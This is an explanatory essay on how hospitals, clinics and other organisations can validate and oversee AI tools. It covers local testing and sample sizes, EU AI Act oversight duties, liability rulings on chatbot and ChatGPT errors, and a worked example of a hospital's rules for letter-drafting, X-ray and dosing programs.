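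Institutions need to test AI systems on their own cases, as a sepsis alarm used in many American hospitals shows. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alarm scored each patient's risk of it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the alarm against 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, while the developer had reported 76–83%. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. That model is old and much simpler than current AI, but a developer's patients, records and definitions may still differ from the buyer's.

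At the skin clinic, local testing could have four stages:

1. The clinic runs the mole program on past photographs for which it has biopsy results, leaving out any that the supplier used in training.
2. The program rates new patients' moles for a few months without anyone seeing the ratings. This catches problems that old, tidy records conceal, such as poor lighting in one of the consulting rooms.
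3. Doctors see the ratings on randomly chosen days, and the clinic compares their decisions on those days with their decisions on the others.
4. After that, the clinic keeps checking a sample of cases for as long as it uses the program.

The third stage matters because the first two measure only the program, and patients are affected by what doctors do with it. The Copenhagen dispatchers showed that good alerts can change very little. Even so, many buyers would be tempted to skip this stage.

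The first stage requires more photographs when the disease is rare. If one photographed mole in 50 is a melanoma, 1,000 photographs will contain about 20 melanomas. If the program catches 18 of 20, its detection rate in the test is 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. To know the rate to within five percentage points, the clinic would need around 140 melanomas, or 7,000 photographs.

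The clinic could save time by collecting old photographs of confirmed melanomas until they made up half of its test set. If those melanomas were typical, the test would give a fair estimate of the share of melanomas the program catches, but it would greatly overstate how often the program's warnings are right. A program that correctly classifies 90% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles would be right in 90% of its warnings on the test set, but in only about 16% of them in the clinic, where one mole in 50 is a melanoma.

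Small clinics with too few cases to evaluate an AI system on their own could pool their results. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that when many organisations buy the same system, a shared weakness can cause failures across all of them. For the same reason, when one clinic finds a fault, every other customer benefits from knowing about it. A professional body or health service could collect such findings and publish them separately for each kind of patient.

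The clinic should keep checking the program after deployment because the supplier can update it overnight. It should test each new version on a set of photographs that the supplier never sees, and its contract should require advance notice of updates. It should also re-examine a random sample of moles that both the program and the doctor classified as harmless, to find melanomas that both missed.

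### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and courts, as well as AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Under Article 14, suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

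Article 4 is broader and covers suppliers and users of AI whether or not the system is high-risk. The original version, which began to apply in February 2025, requires them to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy".

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Anyone planning around either article should use the current consolidated text instead of the 2024 version.

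A duty to oversee protects people only if overseers can tell good output from bad. Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer can reverse any answer, which fixes it if it was wrong but introduces an error if it was right. The first reviewer in this table reverses a fifth of all answers with no idea which are wrong, while the second has some ability to tell.

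| | Wrong answers reversed (of 10) | Right answers reversed (of 90) | Right after review (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Reviewer who can't tell | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Reviewer who can partly tell | 6 | 4 | 92 |

The second reviewer does better than the first, and so would a reviewer who never overrode the system. But an inspector who looked only at the log would see that the first reviewer overrode the system 20 times and the second 10 times, and might conclude that the first was more careful. The inspector needs to know how each reviewer handles cases with known answers, including some in which the system is right.

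Kasneci and Kasneci list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden dangers of AI and point out that human review can fail when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Article 26 covers authority and perhaps time, as a form of support. It is harder for a law to ensure that reviewers have evidence. A recruiter who sees only a score and a CV can't discover that the score is wrong, however well trained and senior. The American judges who overrode risk scores had full authority and plenty of experience, but most still did worse than the algorithm.

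Human oversight also serves to catch and stop problems that show up in a system's overall results. A manager may notice that a hiring program has rejected every applicant over 50 this month and switch it off, without knowing which of them deserved an interview. The duty to monitor overall results and the power to stop a system are therefore worth having even where case-by-case review adds nothing.

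The literacy duty in Article 4 has a similar weakness, because an employer could satisfy it with a course that reduces people's reliance on AI without making them better at spotting its errors. The courses that researchers have tested often had this result. There is no good evidence yet that Article 4 has improved anyone's decisions. An employer can test whether training works by giving staff a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs to judge before and after the course.

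### Who pays for an unchecked answer

Courts have mostly treated AI errors as failures to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction after booking, but another page on the site correctly stated that they couldn't. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

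When a professional uses the tool, the courts instead place the burden of checking on the professional. In *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them after the other side couldn't find them. The judge fined them $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from cases like these that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, and that a disclaimer gives an organisation only limited protection.

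These rulings put the duty to check AI output on whoever can do it most easily. Air Canada could compare its chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, and a lawyer can look up a case in a minute. Neither ruling requires anyone to refuse AI, and lawyers who read every case they cite don't risk a penalty for invented ones. It is less clear whether such penalties work. Courts in several countries have continued to sanction lawyers for invented citations, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without the fines.

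Liability can also be biased against relying on AI. A patient harmed because a doctor followed a program's wrong advice can point to that advice, but one harmed because the doctor ignored right advice may never learn that it existed. If organisations pay for the first kind of error and rarely for the second, their lawyers will tend to recommend refusing the advice even where this makes patients less safe. The records needed to correct this bias could also expose a hospital to more lawsuits. A legislature could reduce that risk by protecting internal safety records from use in court, as some already do for other medical errors.

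### Rules inside an organisation

Staff need an approved tool for each job in which they already use AI. Banning consumer chatbots without providing an alternative gives them the strongest reason to use a private account. Surveys suggest that approval alone is not enough, since many workers keep using outside tools even where their employer encourages AI, some because those tools are better. Employers should find out what people use and why before choosing what to buy. There is no good comparison of data leaks before and after a company provided a secure alternative.

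Making disclosure safe is harder. Employers can promise not to penalise people for admitting to AI use, but a similar assurance didn't stop Almog's freelancers from relying less on AI when they were watched. Controlling who sees the information would probably work better. The colleague who checks a letter needs to know that a chatbot drafted it, but the manager who decides on the writer's promotion doesn't. An organisation could attach a note about AI use to the draft and delete the note after the check. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but researchers haven't yet tested it in a workplace.

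Rules should also vary with what could go wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci propose three levels for AI agents. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need a person to confirm them explicitly with the evidence on display, and high-risk actions need independent verification. They offer no measurements in support. The scheme is sensible if the organisation grades risk by what a program can do, such as add or cancel a biopsy, as well as by how serious the disease is.

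Incident reports should cover correct advice that people rejected as well as wrong advice that they accepted. Rejecting correct advice was much more common in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, but an ordinary reporting system would miss almost all of these cases, because staff report events, and ignoring a correct suggestion doesn't look like one. To find these cases, the organisation needs to record the person's first answer, the advice and the final decision, and compare them with the outcome when it is known. Managers shouldn't use the record to discipline individuals, because a doctor who expects to be disciplined for every mistaken override will stop overriding the program, even when it is wrong. The problem is well established, but there is no evidence on whether such reports improve the use of AI.

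Regular work without AI might preserve skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of automation had weakened their handling of aircraft. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill at all, and none tested whether regular unaided sessions prevent it. Such sessions are easier to justify because they also measure how well staff currently perform alone, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the program is still helping. If an organisation has good evidence that AI prevents serious harm, it can hold these sessions on old cases so that no patient goes without it.

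### One hospital, three rules

An imaginary hospital uses one program to draft letters to patients and their family doctors, another to flag possible cancers on chest X-rays, and a third to calculate drug doses. Distrusting all three equally would ignore differences in how they fail and in the chances to catch their mistakes. All figures in this example are invented.

Doctors may freely use the chatbot to draft letters but must read each one before signing it. The draft shows each diagnosis, drug and dose beside the line in the patient's record that it came from. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how weakly supported output can lose its uncertainty as it becomes a polished document, and "possible asthma" in the notes could easily become "asthma" in a letter. A second doctor therefore compares 100 signed letters a month, half of them written without AI, with the patients' records.

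The comparison with ordinary letters matters because doctors make mistakes in those too. If serious errors were clearly more common in the AI drafts, the hospital would restrict the chatbot to simple letters. If they were clearly less common, it could let appointment reminders go out unread. Small differences would take a long time to find. To reliably detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, the hospital would need to check about 2,300 letters of each kind, which would take nearly four years at this rate. Meanwhile, it should investigate each serious error.

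Where a hospital uses an AI program to flag X-rays, a radiologist reads each one and records an opinion before seeing the program's flags. If the program flags an X-ray that the radiologist had cleared, a second radiologist reads it without knowing why it came back. The program can add a second reading but can't cancel the first. Suppose it sends back 400 of the 20,000 X-rays the hospital takes in a year, and the second radiologist finds ten cancers among them. At three minutes each, the extra readings take 20 hours, or two hours for each cancer found.

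That would be an excellent use of a radiologist's time, but if the extra readings found only one cancer a year, the hospital might do better to spend the 20 hours elsewhere. It would also reconsider if the flags led to further tests for many healthy patients. Before letting the program clear X-rays by itself, the hospital would need much stronger evidence, ideally a randomised trial in similar hospitals that followed patients long enough to discover missed cancers. The Swedish breast-screening trial wouldn't be enough, since it tested a different kind of image and at least one radiologist still read every scan.

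Staff may not take drug doses from a general chatbot. They may use the dosing program only as a check. A doctor prescribes first, and if the program's dose differs by more than a set amount, a pharmacist works out the right dose independently before a nurse gives the drug. Separate software blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, whether a person or the program proposed it. This follows Kasneci and Kasneci's recommendation that the power to authorise an action should lie outside the model that proposes it.

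This rule is stricter than the one for X-rays because a nurse may give the drug within minutes, whereas a radiologist can reread an X-ray the next day. In emergencies, when waiting for a pharmacist would be more dangerous than a slightly wrong dose, the doctor's dose stands if it is within the fixed limits.

Too many warnings would defeat the rule. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. The hospital should count how often the pharmacist sides with the program. If that happened in only one disagreement out of 50, the hospital would raise the difference needed to trigger a check, or replace the program.

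The hospital could loosen the rule for one drug at a time if the results are good. Suppose pharmacists check 3,000 doses of a common antibiotic and find 15 serious errors by the doctors and none by the program. The program's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, well below the doctors' 1 in 200. The hospital could then let the program propose the dose of this antibiotic first, and a pharmacist would still check it. It would keep the old rule for newborns unless the test had included enough of them. If one serious overdose passed every check, the hospital would suspend the new rule until it knew the cause. Any new version of the program would have to pass the test again.
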